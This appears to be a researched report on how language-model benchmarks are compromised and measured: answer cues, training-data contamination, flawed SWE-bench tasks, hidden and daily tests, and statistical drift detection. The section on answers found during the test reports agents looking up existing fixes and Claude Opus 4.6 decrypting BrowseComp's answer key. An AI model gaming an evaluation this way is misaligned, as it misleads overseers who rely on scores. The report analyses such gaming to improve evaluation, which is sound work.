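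The method doesn't work for every question. "Which of the following is true?" can't be answered without the list of options, and other questions have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed both kinds, which eliminated more than half of their items and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Any errors in the original answer key also carry over to the reference answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get credit for a vague answer or for naming several possibilities. Developers would have a reason to encourage such answers if these scores became important.

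### Keeping the options but changing the test

Adding options reduces blind guessing, but the extra options can introduce new cues to the answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra options in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. By the guessing formula, it could identify 34% of the answers on MMLU-Pro without guessing, compared with 19% on MMLU. Raman and colleagues used models without such training and usually found MMLU-Pro harder to exploit than MMLU, so ordinary models don't use all of the available cues.

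Attempts to filter out the cues have had mixed results. GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, was built to be harder to answer from the options alone. Ordinary models do score lower on it, but the trained model scored 93%, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. Cao and colleagues removed every item that any of their models answered correctly without the question in at least two of four shuffled versions. A model guessing at random would do that 26% of the time, so with 17 models the filter must also discard many sound items. One of the six benchmarks had too few items left to use.

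Raman and colleagues had more success by changing when the options appear. In their method, the model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must immediately reply with a letter. They found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free answers this way. The method works only if the evaluator can switch off further reasoning at the second step, which isn't possible with many reasoning models. An alternative is to replace some right answers with "none of the above", which lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points.

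### Estimating performance over many prompts

None of these repairs deals with the wording of the prompt. Testing 100 wordings on 1,000 items would take 100,000 answers. PromptEval, a method from 2024, needs only some of them. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator treats the wordings and items as the rows and columns of a table, collects answers for a balanced sample of the cells and predicts the rest.

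A simple model for such predictions would be

logit(chance of a right answer) = item effect + wording effect

If the model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly with an average wording, a wording with an effect of +0.5 raises that chance to 62%. Each answer helps estimate both the difficulty of its item and the quality of its wording, so the evaluator doesn't have to run any wording on every item. The completed table gives a score for each wording, so the evaluator can report the median and the worst case instead of one arbitrary score. PromptEval also doesn't need results from earlier models.

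A simple sum of effects doesn't predict scores well when a wording lowers them on only certain items. SecEval's prompt tells models to "select the correct answers", but some of its questions sound as if they have just one correct answer. Berriche and colleagues found that models gave a single letter on 10 to 33% of the items that required several. The evaluator would have to include the type of item in the prediction. Otherwise, the table would show lower scores even for items that the wording doesn't affect.

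### What multiple choice is still good for

Multiple choice remains popular because it is cheap to mark and the same response gets the same mark every time. Answer matching depends on a second model, which a company may withdraw or change, though evaluators can avoid this by downloading one and keeping it. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched ones. A model that scores well only on answer matching may have learned to fool the second model.

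Multiple-choice rankings are usable for coarse comparisons. Even after Cao and colleagues removed the items that models could answer without seeing the question, large models such as Qwen2-72B kept their lead over small ones. The order is less reliable among models of similar strength. When Chandak and colleagues switched to free answers, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the ranking, while several open models dropped, some by statistically significant margins. A developer choosing between two similarly strong models for a chatbot should therefore compare their free answers, since the chatbot's users won't supply a list of options.

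## What happens when test questions get into the training data?

How much contamination adds to a score depends on what the model could already do. Suppose a model would get a share a of the items right unaided, and has memorized the answers to a share c of them, spread evenly over easy and hard items. The memorized answers help only on items that it would otherwise have failed, so

inflation of the score = c × (1 − a)

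If 10% of the answers have leaked, a model that would otherwise score 40% gains 6 points, but one that would score 90% gains only 1. Many items can therefore leak without raising the best scores much.

### How test items reach a model

Benchmark builders usually publish their questions and answers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Model developers gather training text from the web in bulk, so they may collect the test files too. Some builders add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a file as test material, so that developers can filter the file out. But people also discuss the questions in blog posts, teaching materials and forums, often with worked solutions and without the canary string. Paraphrases and translations are even harder to catch, because filters usually look for matching runs of words.

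Test material can also enter during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples. Developers may choose or write examples that resemble a well-known test, and some may be copies of its questions.

The answers to benchmarks built from public software projects were usually online before the benchmarks existed. Sometimes the question itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review of SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. The review found that 32.67% of successful repairs had a solution in the bug report or its comments. An agent with a web browser can also find answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data.

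### Remembering answers and practicing the task

Training on material similar to a test can raise a model's score even if the model memorizes none of the answers. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, separated this effect from memorization by deliberately contaminating small models. They used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems that comes with a separate training set. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA2-7B on general instructions, with or without added mathematics problems, and tested each copy on GSM8K and on a second set of mathematics problems.

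| Material added to the general instructions | GSM8K (%) | Second set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K's official training set | 35.0 | 24.6 |
| Paraphrases of half the test items | 33.4 | 23.3 |
| Half the test items, once | 40.5 | 26.7 |
| Half the test items, five times | 80.0 | 23.7 |

Training on the test items five times added 60 points on GSM8K but less than 3 on the second set, so nearly all of that gain came from memorization. Training on the official training set, which contains no test items, added 15 points on GSM8K and less than 4 on the second set. Developers are free to use that set, but practice on this type of problem made the model look better at mathematics in general than it was. Paraphrased test items helped about as much as the official training set, so you couldn't tell from the score alone which one a model had been trained on.

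These models were small and saw the items at the very end of training. An item that appears once among trillions of tokens of web text probably has a weaker effect.

### How evaluators look for contamination

The most direct check for leaked questions is to split each one into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and count how many of them occur in the training data. Usually only the developer has that data, so outsiders search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, entered the start of each of 513 MMLU questions into a search engine and looked at the extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained both more than 30% of its eight-word runs and the exact text of the right answer.

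This method flagged 13.8% of the questions. But a page on the web may never have entered a particular model's training data, and the method misses paraphrases. The estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores comes from multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so it isn't a measurement either.

Another check compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a test item and to several rewordings of it. For each version, the evaluator records the probability of each token given the text before it and averages the logarithms. If the original wording is far more probable than the rewordings, the model has probably seen it. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, most models available only through a company's servers don't provide these probabilities. The original may also be more probable because it is more naturally written or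 quotes a famous text. And the check can miss a model that learned the answer from a forum discussion without seeing the question's exact wording.

*Cross-Context Verification* proposes having the model solve a task several times in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized solution will come out the same each time. This doesn't require access to the model's output probabilities, but solutions to an easy task may also match because the task has only one natural solution.

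Evaluators can also hide part of a test question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of their 513 questions, told the model which option was right and asked for the missing text. Knowing the subject usually doesn't reveal which wrong answers the question's author invented, so a model that reproduces one exactly may have seen the question in training. Six models did so 14.2% of the time on average. When the researchers instead hid a long word in the question, the models restored it 47.4% of the time.

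But a model can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and can easily guess a hidden option if the others follow a pattern. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization. This is too high to use as a contamination rate, because they counted every restored word, and every option that shared half its words with the original, as a sign of memorization. Their results for DeepSeek-R1 also look like the product of a marking fault. The model scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, where guessing gives 25%, and never restored a word exactly.

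The last method is to compare scores on old items with scores on newly written ones. It requires only access to the model, and it measures how much scores are inflated instead of looking for traces of exposure. However, it is hard to make the new items exactly as difficult as the old ones, and a lower score might only mean that the new items are harder. The comparison also misses the effect of practice, because practice raises both scores.

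A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), found that no detection method was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Old questions against new ones

The best-known comparison uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that the data company Scale AI commissioned in 2024 to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Those models already solved nearly all the problems, so memorized answers could add little to their scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops.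 This relationship explained only about a third of the differences between models, so test text in the training data was probably not the whole cause.

Rewording old test questions takes less work than writing new ones. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 13.6 points for Llama-3.3-70B to a gain of 8.9 points for GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and a paraphrase can accidentally make a question easier or harder.

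A third approach is to sort existing items by their similarity to the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two short programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, that found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5% between the most and least similar items. These gaps probably overstate the effect of memorization, since a problem that resembles a lot of existing code may also be easier.

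### The SWE-bench Verified case

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became the standard test of coding agents. Each of its 500 tasks comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. The benchmark's software then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model solves the task only if every test passes. To select the 500 tasks, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each, and discarded those the engineers found unfair.

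OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts.

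The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they examined. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task on pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the task described. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one fault, but its tests check repairs for three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

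The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 have serious flaws. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

The flawed tasks also helped reveal memorized fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. A skilled programmer who didn't know Django's later history would probably have failed the task.

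OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could see the original fix and try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the information itself.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, wrote out the fix for a Django bug that let usernames end with a line break. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a code comment from a fix to an astronomy library.

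OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The flawed tests made this worse, because a model that remembered the original fix could meet requirements that the task never stated. The probes show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many or estimate how much scores would fall without that exposure.

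Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect. They first had experts reveal each task to a model piece by piece and look for details in its replies that nobody had given it. Each model showed signs of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it produced parts of the actual fix or its tests. The larger figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file, which it might have guessed. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study in which models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% on outside material.

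Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the fault report, renamed files and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the fault. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Reworded report only | New names only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
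| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 most leaked tasks | 56.7 | not tested | not tested | 42.3 |

Rewording the report made little or no difference, while the new names caused a large part of the drop. This may be partly because models could no longer recall memorized fixes. But the disguise also keeps a model from using its general familiarity with popular projects like Django, which would help it in real work too. The new names may also describe the code less well than the old ones.

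To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks this model solved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The disguise may therefore still have made tasks harder, so the drops of 6 to 14 points are best read as an upper limit on what these models gained from remembering the tasks themselves.

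Some evidence points to a small effect. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark built from public projects, the models' successful solutions to code-restructuring tasks bore little resemblance to the original changes. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, although a model could still have remembered the general approach. The original SWE-bench paper found that difficulty didn't depend on when a project had resolved the issue, and *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites this as a reason to think contamination has a limited impact. But that finding dates from 2023, and later models have had more chances to see the tasks.

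OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probes had found fewer and milder leaks there, none of which contained a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, mostly for similar reasons. Ganhotra points out that by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, in notes to the scores they published with new models.

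### Answers found during the test

A coding agent can look up a fix during a test instead of remembering it from training. A short DoNews news item, *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”*, reports that in June 2026 the coding company Cursor examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's change history. When Cursor blocked access to both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

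Opus 4.8 lost only about a sixth of its successes, so it could evidently solve most of the tasks it had looked up. The block may also have kept it from reading ordinary documentation, in which case copied fixes account for less than 14 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the history of changes. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI prevents such copying by cutting off the network and deleting all history after the date of the bug report.

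A research agent's job is to search the web, so evaluators can't simply disconnect it. But they can read its logs, which provide much more direct evidence than any test for memorized training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for three kinds of leak on six medical benchmarks. They matched the addresses in the agent's search results against sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, and measured the longest run of text that each visited page shared with the question. A judge model then checked whether the page also contained the answer. People reviewed the flagged answers on two of the benchmarks and confirmed about 95% on one and all of them on the other.

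On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found explicit answers to about a quarter of the questions by searching. It got about 97% of these right, compared with 84% of the questions for which it found benchmark-related pages but no question text or answer. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaked answers added roughly 3 points to its overall score. Searching added 15 points in total, so most of the gain was probably legitimate.

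Wang and colleagues estimate that the largest score inflation was 4 points, on a group of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 and its score on the 77 for which no search returned a benchmark-related page. But those 77 may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so finding these answers could have added at most 2 points.

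The effect was smaller still on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Anthropic later flagged 11 problems that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways, and ran them again with the leaks removed. The agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reported that the same correction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

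Even when a benchmark stops a model from looking up answers, the model can still use any it memorized in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks and stops agents from retrieving fixes during the test. But the projects and their fixes were public before developers trained the models it evaluates. Ruling out memorization requires items that are newer than the model or that its developer has never been able to collect.

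## Do fresh, hidden or daily tests give sounder scores?

Benchmark builders can write questions after a model's training has ended, have a program generate new ones for each test, or keep the questions private. Each makes it less likely that a model has memorized the answers. But changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores from different dates, and hiding them makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key.

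### Questions newer than the model

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions, many based on recent material. In one task, a model reorders the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary. In another, it corrects typos that a program has inserted into the abstract of a recent scientific paper. The right answer is the original abstract, so a model that had memorized it would have an advantage. A program marks all the answers.

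White and colleagues plan to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, which would renew the whole benchmark in six months. They keep new questions private for a month and then publish them, so anyone can check the answer key. The other five sixths are already public, so a recently trained model may have seen them, and White and colleagues rightly call the benchmark "contamination-limited".

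After two updates, the models tested on every version scored about 1.2% lower on average. White and colleagues attribute this to harder questions, since they prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks. A new model's score can therefore be compared only with scores on the same version. To keep the leaderboard consistent, they expect to run up to 50 models on 200 questions every month, which means up to 10,000 answers.

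The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, but this is limited evidence that it is stable. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000, so about nine tenths of the questions stayed the same each time. The 40 models also ranged from very small to very large, so most pairs were easy to rank. After later, larger changes, *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind leaderboard claims, counts 21 tasks in seven categories, up from 18 in six. The overall score is the mean of the category scores, so a new category reduces the weight of all the others.

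*LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduces a similar benchmark for programming, with problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder. Each problem has a publication date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after the model's training ended. The dates also help detect contamination. White and colleagues cite studies in which models did far worse on contest problems published after their training data ended than on earlier ones.

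Relying on fresh problems makes the test smaller, because a fair comparison of two models can only use problems newer than both. If the contest sites supply 30 suitable problems a month and the newer model's training ended three months ago, the evaluator has 90 problems, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points at 70% accuracy. Waiting longer would provide more problems, but by then the model may be out of date. The evaluator also has to trust the developer's stated training date, which may not cover later fine-tuning.

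### Questions generated by a program

Some of LiveBench's tasks don't need recent material because a program can produce new questions at any time. In its zebra puzzles, several people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby, and the model has to work out who has what from a list of clues. A generator can choose an arrangement at random and add true clues until no other arrangement fits. The number of possible arrangements grows from 216 for three people with three attributes to about 25 billion for five people with five attributes, so memorizing individual answers doesn't help with the larger puzzles.

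Scores on generated questions are relatively easy to compare over time, because the same program with the same settings produces questions of about the same difficulty. Outsiders can run the program and check its answers. Models being compared should still get the same questions, since otherwise one may get an easier set by chance.

However, developers can also run the program and train a model on as many examples as they like. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on such examples inflated GSM8K scores even when those examples included no test items. Changing only the numbers in an old question offers even less protection. White and colleagues describe a study that did this to MATH, a set of competition problems, and found lower scores for some models. They point out that the altered problems still closely resemble what models have probably seen in training.

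Generators also work only where a program can calculate the answer, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots to do. A fault in the program can spoil every question it produces.

### Questions kept private

Private questions can stay the same for years, so scores from different dates can be compared directly. They can also cover tasks that no program could generate. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, has 113 problems from private code bases, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with it.

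But outsiders have to trust the owner of a private benchmark, because they can't check its questions themselves. OpenAI's engineers found the unfair tests in SWE-benchVerified by reading its tasks. An owner can reduce the problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the questions, or by publishing old questions after replacing them, as LiveBench does.

A hidden test also becomes less private with use. To test a model that runs only on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send the company the questions. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the company could have the questions solved and add them to its training data. The test's secrecy then depends on the company's promises about customer data.

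One part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark doesn't need to be secret because it uses problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*, a program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet. There is no answer to leak until someone solves the problem and publishes the solution. Such problems are hard to find, and a handful of them won't give a useful percentage score.

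### Do hidden tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for what makes a benchmark saturate, meaning that its best models score too close together to be told apart. They recorded 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks and calculated an index from the top five scores on each:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

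The index is close to 1 when the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, it treated a test of n items as if it had only √n. A benchmark with 10,000 items and top scores around 90% then counts as highly saturated if the gap is 2.5 points, although by the usual formula that gap is about six standard errors. When the study used the real number of items instead, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Its ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more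 reliable than its count of saturated ones.

Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation can keep a benchmark useful for longer, but acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference, since the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Benchmarks built from templates didn't differ significantly from the rest.

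Hiding the test data made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy halved the share of saturated benchmarks from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

Saturation and contamination are different problems. If five models can solve 95% of a hidden test without having seen the answers, the test is saturated but its scores are sound. A leaked test can be unsaturated and still give unsound scores. For example, if five models would each score 60% unaided but have memorized between 0 and 20% of the answers, the inflation formula for leaked answers puts their scores between 60% and 68%. The test would appear to separate the models well, but the differences would reflect only how much each had memorized. The study therefore gives test builders a reason not to rely on secrecy to keep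 a test difficult, but it doesn't show that secrecy fails to prevent memorization.

### A hidden test that runs every day

GardenBench, by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, combines private questions with daily testing. Its 11 suites of short tasks include identifying birds, counting the clothes in a wardrobe, reading transit maps and finding a sentence among random letters. A full run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. The published results cover August 17 to 31, 2026, and the paper lists 16 models.

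The paper gives the number of tests as 105 in one place and 102 in another, but the suites in its table add up to 107. That total would drop to 102 without the five tests in which a model answers questions about itself. Readers can't count the tests themselves because the dataset is private.

An answer passes only if it exactly matches the expected text. In one item, the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, and the model must use the rule f(x) = 25 − x to decode HOZBVW. It must reply SLAYED and nothing else. GPT-5.5 passed all the cipher tests, while Claude Fable 5 passed only 15%. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions not to, which counts as a failure. Fable 5's score therefore probably reflects extra text more than an inability to decode words. A model also fails if it takes longer than five minutes, so a slow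 server can lower its score.

Some of the most expensive models weren't meant to run daily. The schedule lists GPT-5.5 as weekly, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as "bi-weekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results don't fit this schedule. It averaged 12.67% on the ten wardrobe tests, which requires at least 15 runs with pass-or-fail marking. Either the model ran every day, or the average covers a longer period.

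Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw scores and rankings change from day to day, and suggest that models may be improving and degrading after release. But models also vary in their answers when nothing about them has changed. Suppose that 20 of the 107 items are coin tosses for a model and that it always gives the same result on the rest. The standard deviation of its daily score is then

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 107 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

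The difference between two such models' daily scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If the true lead were 1 point, the better model would still score lower on roughly a third of days, so the swaps in first place aren't evidence that either model changed.

GardenBench's averaging can add to the noise. It weights every suite equally, so one answer in the five-item suite moves the overall score by 1.8 points. DeepSeek's two models can't process images, so they took only the four text suites, where the same answer moves their overall score by 5 points. They also had the largest daily fluctuations, as one would expect from a shorter test.

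The best evidence for a real change comes from a trial run in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record of almost 75% on July 26, then dropped slightly the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced it had changed the model. That change may explain the drop, but a score that follows a record high is usually lower anyway. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found no consistent upward or downward trend for any model in August.

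### Did GPT-4 get worse at identifying primes?

A similar claim caused a dispute in 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

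Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always called these prime too, while the June version nearly always called them composite. The model's usual guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the original test contained only primes.

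Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. The table shows the percentage of right answers. The figures for composites alone are derived from their overall results and the earlier result on primes.

| GPT-4 version | Primes | Composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| June 2023 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |

This still looks like a large decline, but the two groups used different kinds of composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about two thirds of composites can be recognized by their last digit, because it is even or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a prime factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize easy composites but not hard ones.

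The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead depended on writing out the steps. When Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy numbers", defined by a simple rule about digits, lay in a given range, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version again gave almost no reasoning. A switch from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite" can't explain this second drop.

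Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires mainly in its initial training, from behavior, which later fine-tuning can easily change. They found no evidence of lost capability, and the later results are compatible with that, because a different prompt might have made the June version reason as before. But the service had got worse for a company whose software relied on the old prompt.

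### How to detect a real change

Deployed models sometimes get worse. Anthropic described such problems with Claude in September 2025, and an independent group responded by testing Claude Code daily on part of SWE-Bench Pro, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

An evaluator should compare results item by item to distinguish a decline from noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model harms its accuracy. The test ignores items that both versions get right or both get wrong, and counts those that changed from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c). If accuracy hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

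If 15 of GardenBench's 107 items flip between two days, ten from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the score drops by 4.7 points. This is weak evidence of a decline, because 15 fair coin tosses give at least ten heads 15% of the time. With ten times as many items and the same proportions, the chance of such a lopsided split would be less than one in 10,000.

On one small open model, Kübler and colleagues used this method to confirm a drop of only 0.79% across several benchmarks. Treating the two scores as independent would have overestimated the noise and made the drop harder to detect. Their formulas also show how large a test has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm,

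number of items ≈ share of items that flip × (2.49 / d)²

If 10% of items flip, the requirements are as follows.

| True drop in accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 250 |
| 2 points | about 1,550 |
| 1 point | about 6,200 |

By this formula, comparing two single days on GardenBench would reliably detect only drops of at least 7 or 8 points. Daily testing can detect smaller drops if the evaluator averages several days. In the example with 20 coin-toss items, comparing the average of the 15 days before a suspected change with the average of the 15 days after it could reveal a drop of about 2 points. Because the items stay the same, the only noise is in the responses, and averaging reduces it. The result applies only to those 107 tasks, and the evaluator would have to choose the date of the change beforehand, for example from a company's announcement. Comparing each of 16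 models' scores with the previous day's over 15 days means 224 comparisons, of which about 11 would raise a false alarm at the 5% level.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for these statistics. Computers round their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Kübler and colleagues explain that a model's answer can therefore depend on the hardware or on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. They cite differences of up to 9% in the accuracy of reasoning models from such causes alone. Running an unaltered downloaded model alongside the others is a useful precaution, because if its score also changes, the cause may be the harness or ordinary noise.

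Evaluators can save money by leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro almost in half this way while keeping most of the items that reveal a decline. The shortened test is good for detecting change, but its percentage score no longer estimates accuracy on the full benchmark.

Checking only whether a model has changed at all costs even less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly records the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens and tests whether they have shifted by more than their usual variation. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs these probabilities, which only some companies provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the case where a user sees only the model's replies. Neither method can determine whether the model got better or worse, so a detected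 change is best treated as a reason to run the larger item-by-item test.

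## Can models or crowds grade open-ended answers reliably?

Two good cover letters may have hardly anything in common, and the same is true of advice about a difficult landlord or a long conversation about a novel. Exact marking and matching to a reference answer therefore don't work for these tasks, so a grader has to read each answer and judge how good it is. Experts are expensive, so evaluators mostly rely on crowds of volunteers and other language models.

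### Turning votes into ratings

The best-known crowd evaluation is on Arena, a website that began, by its own account, as a PhD project at UC Berkeley. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating R such that

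chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Arena's software searches for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. If model A has a rating of 1300 and model B has 1200, the chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 64%, or odds of 1.78 to 1. The ratings also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If B leads C by 100 points as well, the odds multiply to 3.16 to 1, so A should beat C 76% of the time.

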